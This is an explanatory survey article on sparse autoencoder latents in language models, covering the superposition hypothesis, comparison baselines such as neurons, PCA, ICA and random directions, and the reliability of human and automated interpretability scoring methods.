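# Interpretability of sparse dictionary latents compared with neurons and random baselines in language models

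## Neurons, dictionary latents and the superposition hypothesis

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can describe. Each part, called a latent, has a direction in the space of the model's activity, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions in that space. Since 2023, several groups have reported that latents are easier to describe in words than the model's neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. They took this as evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more things than it has dimensions. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes control experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting point score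 close to fully trained ones on several of the usual tests.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. At each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. They multiply the residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiply by a second matrix to get back to the original length. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

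A neuron is one entry of that longer vector, after the nonlinearity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic analyzed a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons.

Neurons are a natural thing to look at because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by first considering a vector that passes only through matrix multiplications, such as a word embedding. Multiplying the vector by any invertible matrix $M$ and putting $M^{-1}$ into the weights that follow leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but changes what every coordinate means. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status. Once a ReLU acts on each entry, such a change of coordinates no longer preserves the outputs in general, because ReLU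 treats the coordinate axes differently from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer like this has a "privileged basis", and they use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in such a basis.

The residual stream mostly lacks a privileged basis, though its coordinates are not entirely arbitrary in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note that transformers tend to store information along these coordinates, probably because the Adam optimiser used in training has finite precision. However, they scored the coordinates as no more interpretable than random directions.

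### Polysemantic neurons

Neurons often make poor units of explanation because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who knows that this neuron is active learns little about what the model is processing.

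Searching the same model neuron by neuron can miss a feature that a dictionary latent captures. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires mainly on Arabic script, then looked for a neuron that does the same. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and just one of the 20 was Arabic. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The latent's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons.

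Some apparent polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of inputs that share a word but not its meaning with pairs that share a meaning but not the word, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Neuron overlap was consistently higher for pairs that shared a word. A neuron that fires for both a lender's bank and a river's bank may therefore just be tracking the word "bank", and a metric that counts these as two concepts overstates how much neurons combine separate concepts. They also found that 18–36% of autoencoder latents blend word senses.

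### The superposition hypothesis

Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis concerns features, the variables that the model itself is thought to represent, such as whether the text is in French or whether a quotation is open. Features are hard to define exactly. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and tentatively favor defining a feature as anything a sufficiently large model would dedicate a neuron to.

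In symbols, the hypothesis is that an activation vector $x$ with $n$ dimensions is approximately

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j f_j, \qquad N > n,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$, $a_j$ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and only a few of the $a_j$ differ from zero at any one time. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and an active feature then looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It costs little if features are rare, since two overlapping features are then seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false signals.

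Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which is worth following because it shows where each condition enters. Two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently. The network has a single number to store them in, and it stores $h = a_1 - a_2$. To read them back, take $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. This is exactly right when neither feature is active and when only one is. It fails only when both are, because they cancel to zero, and that happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that the readout captures is

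$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 0.99 when each feature is active one time in a hundred. Without the ReLU, the best possible linear readout captures half the variance however rare the features are. The expected total error of the shared code is $2p^2$, against $p$ for a code that stores one feature perfectly and ignores the other, so sharing wins whenever $p$ is below one half.

Networks can learn such codes without being explicitly trained to. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress synthetic features into a narrow layer and reconstruct them. Given five features of varying importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, a network kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. A purely linear network never did this.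 These are toy models with known features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

Some researchers have also relaxed the assumption that each feature is a single direction. *Towards Monosemanticity* raised the possibility of multidimensional "feature manifolds", and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds on a version of the hypothesis in which every feature may occupy a small subspace. This affects any argument that relies on counting features, because one two-dimensional feature could appear as a family of latents.

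### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

That a neuron is polysemantic does not imply that its layer is in superposition, because superposition is a property of the layer's whole set of feature directions, not of any one neuron.

If a layer has two neurons and two features, with one feature on each neuron, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The neurons then look polysemantic, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without reference to neurons. A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with that of some other feature in the set, and if one decoder can read all of them back to within a stated tolerance. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the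 features that can be read back at once and checking that this number exceeds the layer's width.

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. They trained a model with activations so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Because language models are trained to minimize this cross-entropy loss, which is lower for the polysemantic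 neuron, Bricken and colleagues concluded that no architectural change would make them fully monosemantic.

Superposition can also occur in layers that have no neurons in the strict sense, such as the residual stream, and therefore no polysemantic neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, a method that looks for sparse sums might recover those directions. A long vector generally can't be reconstructed from a shorter projection of it, because many long vectors have the same projection. Knowing that the long vector is mostly zeros can make reconstruction possible, and the mathematical field of compressed sensing studies when it does.

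A sparse autoencoder is a cheap approximation to this search. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it takes an activation vector $x$ of length $n$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d .$$

The first equation is the encoder. The vector $z$ has $m$ entries, one for each latent, and holds the latents' activations on this token. $W_e$ is an $m \times n$ matrix whose rows are the directions the latents detect. The bias $b_d$ shifts the centre of the data, and $b_e$ gives each latent an offset, which acts as a threshold if it is negative. The second equation is the decoder. $W_d$ is an $n \times m$ matrix, and its column $i$, which has length 1, is the direction that latent $i$ writes. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is thus a weighted sum of these directions, in the same form as the superposition formula. Training minimises

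$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations, and the number $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes them towards zero. The columns need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise dodge the penalty with tiny activations and huge directions.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler design in which the encoder and decoder share one matrix, because they thought the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Neel Nanda replicated the Anthropic result on another one-layer model and found that separately trained encoder and decoder directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5.

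Later designs mostly change how latent activations are set to zero. The ReLU autoencoder above doesn't fix the number of active latents and uses the penalty to keep it low. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies this limit across a whole batch, keeping an average of $k$ latents per token, so one token can use more than $k$ and another fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

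The full set of latent directions is the dictionary. Its size divided by the number of activation dimensions, $m/n$, is the expansion factor, and a dictionary with a factor above 1 is overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on their 512 neurons with factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents) and studied one with a factor of 8 most closely. The expansion factor can overstate how many latents are in use, since some never fire. Of the 4,096 latents in that main dictionary, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Excluding both groups leaves about seven latents per neuron. For MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues found that in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, which left fewer active latents than neurons.

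Two numbers describe how well an autoencoder works. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, calculated as one minus the squared error divided by the total variance. Lowering L0 generally lowers explained variance. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, they found a smooth trade-off, which they read as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition. Reconstruction error can also worsen the model's predictions. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with its reconstructions raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 25 to 40.

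Papers in this area commonly also call the learned units "features", but a latent is something the autoencoder has learned, and it takes evidence to show that it matches a feature of the model. Bricken and colleagues worried that stronger dictionary-learning algorithms might recover structure from the activations that the model itself cannot access. Partly for this reason, they preferred an autoencoder, whose architecture resembles an MLP layer and whose capabilities should therefore be similar.

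### Rival directions

A claim that latents are interpretable needs a comparison. The usual baselines are neurons, principal components, independent components and random directions. Like a latent, each is a direction in activation space, with a number for each token that measures how far the activation points that way. A researcher can therefore collect the texts that activate any of them, write a description and score it by the same procedure. They differ in how one picks the direction.

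Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on for every dimension. It is the natural way to look for features if a layer stores its most important ones at right angles, as the purely linear toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do.

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the activity is as far as possible from a normal distribution. A mixture of many independent sources tends towards a normal distribution, while a single source usually does not. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a sparse feature should stand out in the same way, with long tails against a roughly normal background of interference. ICA is therefore the most demanding comparison for a sparse autoencoder, because it relies on much the same signature, although in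 its standard form it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. If readable structure had merely been rotated away from the neurons, ICA would have a good chance of finding it.

Random directions use no information about the model at all. Whatever score they earn is what the scoring procedure gives to an arbitrary direction.

The match is imperfect because a latent, unlike a plain direction, has a threshold that can zero out small projections onto its direction. Cunningham and colleagues set negative activations to zero for the random directions and the residual-stream coordinates. They also report that, in a separate check, the autoencoder's extra freedom did not explain its advantage.

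### From readable latents to superposition

The argument that connects these comparisons to superposition has three steps:

1. Latents are more readable than neurons, principal components, independent components and random directions.
2. A layer yields more readable latents than it has dimensions.
3. Therefore the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is to say that it uses superposition.

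The count in step 2 is necessary because step 1 could also be true of a layer whose features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neuron axes. Step 3 then holds only if readable latents correspond to distinct features of the model, though a latent might be readable for other reasons.

Few researchers state the argument this directly. Bricken and colleagues write that several observations, including the number of interpretable latents and the latents' sensible effects on the model's predictions, left them "more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis" is true. They call themselves agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Cunningham and colleagues go further and write that their work indicates that superposition in language models can be resolved.

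Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use autoencoders to measure superposition. They compute the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation, convert it into an "effective" number of features and divide by the number of neurons. They count a ratio above 1 as superposition. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure correlates with it at 0.94. In real language models the true value is unknown, so the ratio's validity depends on the assumption that latents stand for features.

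## How the interpretability of a unit is scored

To argue from readable latents to superposition, researchers need a way to measure readability. They score one unit at a time, which can be a latent, a neuron or a baseline direction. In most methods, a person or a language model reads texts that activate the unit and writes a short description, such as "legal terms and court case references". A judge, also a person or a model, then uses the description to predict where the unit fires on other texts, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. A low score can therefore mean that the unit follows no simple pattern, or that whoever wrote the description missed it.

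### Human ratings and intruder tests

The most direct approach is to have people grade units against a rubric. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used a four-point rubric for judging a description against a text, from 1 for a description unrelated to the text to 4 for one that describes the activation of the tokens. Anthropic's study of latents and neurons used a 14-point rubric.

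Raters should be blind to whether a unit is a latent or a neuron, because those who expect latents to be more interpretable may grade them more generously. Complete blinding is difficult because latents are inactive on most text and neurons often aren't, so an experienced rater may be able to guess the type of unit from its activations alone.

An intruder test scores a unit without using a description of it. The rater sees, say, four texts that activate the unit and one that does not, in random order, and picks the odd one out. The test needs no rubric and has a known chance level, here one in five. Success shows that the activating texts have something in common, but not what it is. The result also depends on the intruder, because among four court rulings a recipe is much easier to spot than a fifth ruling that doesn't activate the unit.

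Whole dictionaries are too large for people to grade this way, so most studies use language models for both stages. Some of the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues scored have 131,000 latents.

### Simulation

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. Cunningham and colleagues adapted the method to latents and to the rival directions, in five steps:

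1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the unit's activation on every token and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, along with the rescaled numbers. GPT-4 writes a description of when the unit fires.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, with five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. GPT-3.5 predicts the activation on each token.
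4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the unit's score.
5. Skip the unit if fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments show any variation in its activation.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for the third step as well. Cunningham and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 because scoring needs the probabilities that the simulating model assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public interface returned those only for GPT-3.5.

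The correlation in step 4 is the ordinary Pearson coefficient. If $s_t$ is the predicted and $a_t$ the actual activation on token $t$, and a bar marks an average over the 640 tokens in the ten fragments, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}} .$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations and about 0 if they are unrelated. Typical values are well below 1. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, a latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, a latent for parts of personal names scored 0.33, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Few neurons score high. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short announcement of the work by Bills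 and colleagues, reports that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues also think it measures the wrong thing. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activity is in whether it fires at all, and a good description should mainly help a judge tell activating texts from non-activating ones.

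In detection, the judge gets the description and five short texts in random order, and answers 1 for each text that fits the description and 0 for each that doesn't. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. For the description "American football positions, specifically the tight end position", marks on "tight end" are correct and marks on "about" and "men" are not. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge would cost about $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation.

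Researchers summarize the judge's answers with either accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen activating text higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counted as half.

Suppose a judge sees 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts, and correctly classifies 45 of the activating and 42 of the non-activating ones. Its accuracy is $(45 + 42)/100 = 0.87$, and guessing would give about 0.50. With only yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of text, 0.90 and 0.84, so it is also 0.87. AUROC can differ from accuracy if the judge gives confidence scores or if the two kinds of text are not equally common.

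The score of 0.87 depends on the even mix of activating and non-activating texts. If the latent fires on one text in a thousand, a random sample of 100,000 texts contains 100 that activate it. The judge finds 90 of them but also wrongly accepts 16% of the other 99,900, about 16,000 texts. So fewer than 1% of the texts the judge accepts would activate the latent.

The chance level also depends on the mix of windows. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) describes how SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, computes accuracy on 14 short windows of text, 10 of them random. If a latent is inactive in all 10 random windows, a judge that labels every window inactive scores $10/14 \approx 0.71$. On a balanced set, the same judge would score 0.5. Both accuracies are called automated interpretability scores, but 0.75 is barely above the baseline on SAEBench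 and fairly good on a balanced set.

### High scores for single words

If a latent fires only on the word "however", GPT-4 will probably describe it as "the word 'however'". A simulator then predicts 10 on each "however" and 0 elsewhere, which gives a correlation near 1, and detection and fuzzing are just as easy. But these high scores don't show what the model has computed. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token and writes it into the residual stream, so a direction that picks out one word can exist before the first layer runs. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also score well.

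Cunningham and colleagues found latents of this kind that fire only on periods, on line breaks or on the token "the". Another of their latents fires on certain apostrophes. Ablating it, which means removing its contribution from the residual stream, mainly made a following "s" less likely. A score based on the texts that activate the latent could not have shown this. OpenAI's announcement gives a similar example of a neuron that fires on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same description would fit both.

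### Which texts go into the score

A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' paper, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall, because it covers nearly all activating texts, but low precision, because it also covers many others. "'Stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". Whether either mistake lowers a score depends on the texts used to compute it.

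Many evaluations use only the texts that activate a unit most strongly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues that these evaluations measure only recall. They ignore the unit's weaker activations and do not test whether other texts that match the description activate the unit.

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from the top activating texts with descriptions written from texts across the whole range of activation. The top texts for one latent in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, suggested that it represented the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Texts from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description based on the whole range scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the description based on the top texts. So the latent may have been responding partly to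 a string of letters.

Descriptions written from the most activating texts are sometimes better than those written from texts across the whole activation range. For one latent, the top texts led to a clear description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection, while texts from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54. Over the full sample of latents, though, random sampling from the whole range did slightly better, with a median of 0.76 against 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.74 against 0.72 on detection. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring only on the most activating texts would have hidden the weakness of the descriptions written from them.

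Including non-activating texts helps measure a description's precision, but random ones are usually too easy. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the data. If a latent fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a random text that doesn't activate it is unlikely to contain the word, so the overly broad description "the word 'stop'" passes the test. Harder negatives would contain the word in the wrong context. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through latents with similar decoder directions, and cite earlier work in which many descriptions did not distinguish such latents.

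Simulation scores also depend on which fragments are used. Cunningham and colleagues normally used top-and-random scoring, the even mixture in step 3 above. The top fragments contain large activations and the random ones mostly small ones, so a roughly correct description can get a decent correlation just by separating the two groups. Scores on random fragments alone were much lower, as Bills and colleagues had also found. Latents still scored higher than the other directions, especially in early layers. Cunningham and colleagues consider random fragments the better test in principle, but with only 640 tokens a random sample will probably miss the strong activations of all but the most common units. They add that the small sample probably understates the advantage of latents, which fire less often than the baselines and so have fewer activations in it.

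### Sparsity and missing units

Sparsity affects scores even when the underlying directions stay the same. Paulo and colleagues scored neurons after keeping only the most active ones on each token and setting the rest to zero. In Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.62 with 32 neurons kept per token and 0.59 with 256. The effect is small, but a fair comparison between latents and neurons has to allow for it.

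On SAEBench, sparsity also changes the test. Wang and colleagues' autoencoders have about 16,000 latents. With an L0 of 50, an average latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens, so a random 21-token window will rarely contain an activation. With an L0 of 820, it fires on 5% of tokens, or about once per window. Many of the ten random windows then contain activations, often weak ones, and rejecting every window no longer scores 0.71. Wang and colleagues report that interpretability scores generally decline as L0 rises. Some of that decline may come from the changed test.

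Very sparse units may not get a score. Cunningham and colleagues skipped units that varied on fewer than 20 fragments. In the 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, on average 30% of the latents in a layer fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, and half of those never fired. Average scores cover only the units that were scored, which matters when the share of readable latents is multiplied by the dictionary's size to estimate how many are readable.

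### The models that describe and judge

Under automated scoring, a unit gets credit only for patterns that the describing model can find. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes struggle with patterns that depend on the previous or next token, and that in their protocol GPT-4 could not test an idea by changing the activations and watching the output. Paulo and colleagues showed their describing model 40 texts of only 32 tokens each, so they expected to miss latents that respond to longer stretches of text.

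Using a more capable model to write the descriptions raises scores up to a point. The median fuzzing score was 0.70 with descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 with the 70B version, and 0.75 with either Claude Sonnet 3.5 or a human writer. Simulation scoring showed a clearer gap between human descriptions (0.36) and those by Llama 70B (0.29), although this comparison covered only 100 latents. Scores also depend on the judge. For the same descriptions, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 with Llama 8B as the judge and 0.76 with Llama 70B.

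These limits may not affect latents and neurons equally. Paulo and colleagues instructed their describer to be concise, and OpenAI also reported a focus on short descriptions in its announcement. A neuron that responds to four clear but unrelated patterns needs a long description, so requiring brevity lowers its score even if each pattern is easy to state. This may be reasonable if the aim is to find units that a person can understand at a glance, but it means that a low score is not evidence that a unit's behavior is random.

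### Stability

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when nothing about the latent does. They scored roughly 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the source of the texts, the random draw of activating examples, the describing model and the wording of the description. For each kind of variation they computed an intraclass correlation,

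$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} ,$$

where the numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across conditions. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
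| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B. For simulation and detection, a new random draw of texts from the same source reordered the latents almost completely. The top ten latents on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. In simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the autoencoder's architecture for less than 7%.

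Average scores were far steadier across the four sources of text, with the mean detection score on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 and the mean simulation score between 0.567 and 0.705. The instability therefore matters most when picking out individual latents by score or ranking similar autoencoders by small differences. It matters less when comparing the averages of latents and neurons, provided that the gap is large and both go through the same pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues drew their texts from only 320,000 tokens per source, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A sparse latent has few activating examples in such a small sample, so larger samples would probably give steadier scores.

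### Agreement between scores and with people

If the scores measure the same property, they should rank latents in a similar order. Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for 800 descriptions of latents in Gemma 2 9B. The rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing and detection correlated at 0.73. Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both depend on identifying the right token, while detection only requires recognizing the right kind of text.

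Scoring methods can disagree widely on a single latent. One description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the judge could confirm that the marked words "is" and "is needed" fit it. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because almost any sentence fits it. A latent for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it is easy to recognize a marked address but hard to predict which parts of it activate the latent.

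To check the scores against human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people apply the four-point rubric to 81 descriptions and 700 texts. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take less compute, one based on text embeddings and one on how much the description helps a model predict the text, reached only 0.32 and 0.34. To check the scale, they also gave the judge descriptions unrelated to the latent. The median score was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, close to the theoretical chance level.

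This is decent evidence that fuzzing and simulation scores track raters' judgments of how well a description fits a text. It is weaker evidence about the latents, because a description that is too broad can fit every text. The good result for fuzzing also seems to conflict with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that fuzzing is the least reliable of the scores. The two studies used different models, judges and sample sizes, and Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 200 texts, so both results could be correct for their own settings.

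*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies stricter tests to the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL in the work of Bills and colleagues. It tests whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its description, and whether the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

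### Scores and effects on the model's output

Some latents are easier to explain by their effects on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but its inputs have no simple description and its detection score is 0.6. For such cases they devised intervention scoring. They increase the latent's activation while the model writes, then measure how much better a judge model can predict the latent's description from the altered text than from ordinary output. They keep the size of the change in the model's predictions fixed, because a large enough increase can make any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe. Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so many latents that are hard to interpret from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe.

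Wang and colleagues tested whether interpretability predicts usefulness for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept by adding a latent's direction to the residual stream. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder's interpretability score was the average SAEBench score of 100 of its latents. For the steering score, a judge model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, addressed the instruction and was fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

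They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$. Ignoring ties, this is the share of autoencoder pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The relation was clearest for the sparsest autoencoders (0.54 at an L0 of 50) and indistinguishable from zero for the densest (−0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820). Some of the positive correlation may be an artifact of the scoring, because the steering judge looks for a concept taken from the latent's description, so a bad description lowers both scores.

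Steering worked poorly for most latents, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability score and its percentage gain from the selection was −0.069, with an interval that includes zero. They concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the latents that steer best. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurement, because the interpretability score is an average over the autoencoder's latents in general, not over the selected ones, and an autoencoder that initially steers badly can more easily show a large percentage gain.

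## Human ratings of latents and neurons

Automated scores are a substitute for human judgment, but few researchers have asked people to compare latents and neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues, who wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment, ran the best-known comparison. They had one person rate latents and neurons from the same small transformer.

### Ratings in a one-layer transformer

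Bricken and colleagues trained the transformer, which has one attention layer and one MLP layer, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They ran it on 40 million passages, recorded the activations of its 512 neurons on 250 tokens from each, and trained autoencoders on about 8 billion of the resulting vectors. The latents seemed sharper to them when they used more data. Four times during training, they looked for latents that had stopped firing and reset them to point towards inputs the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

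The ratings cover the dictionary of 4,096 latents, excluding 460 that never or almost never fired. This exclusion affects what a "typical" latent is. Bricken and colleagues had the impression that almost all of the more active latents were interpretable and almost none of the very rare ones were. In Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, more than half of the latents were very rare, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret. A latent drawn at random from that whole dictionary would often have been uninterpretable.

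Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, did all the ratings, using a rubric that he had written with a colleague. He did not know whether a unit was a latent or a neuron. For each unit he looked at passages in which it fires and at the tokens it promotes, meaning the next tokens that it makes more likely. He formed an interpretation from both and then gave points as follows:

| What the rater judged | Points |
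|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects clearly differ in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum is 14 because the one-point item doesn't apply, and counts as 0, if all the promoted tokens fit. For example, one latent fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and promotes tokens that are common in base64. A rater who was sure of this interpretation and found no exceptions would give 3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 14. A rater who could not think of an interpretation would give 0, because every item depends on having one.

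Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals, or bands of activation strength, from 162 latents and neurons. The median latent interval scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered a latent quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median neuron scored 0, so Jermyn could not form a hypothesis for at least half of the neurons. Latents also scored higher than neurons in Bricken and colleagues' automated scoring.

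### Strong and weak activations

Bricken and colleagues chose the texts Jermyn would see by dividing the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 bands of equal width and sampling evenly from the bands. They sampled this way because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the texts that activate them most. If the neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean had its strongest activations all on Korean text, someone who read only those texts would call it a Korean neuron.

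Latents have a milder version of this problem. Jermyn's interpretations matched their strong activations better than their weak ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent may point at a slight angle to the direction it should have learned. It would then respond strongly to the right inputs, but also weakly to some unrelated ones.

The total score partly hides this weakness. Only the item on activating tokens, worth 5 points, clearly depends on the band. The other items concern the interpretation as a whole. If a rater gave those items the same scores for all of a latent's bands, a band of weak activations that did not fit the interpretation at all could still score 9, above the threshold of 8.

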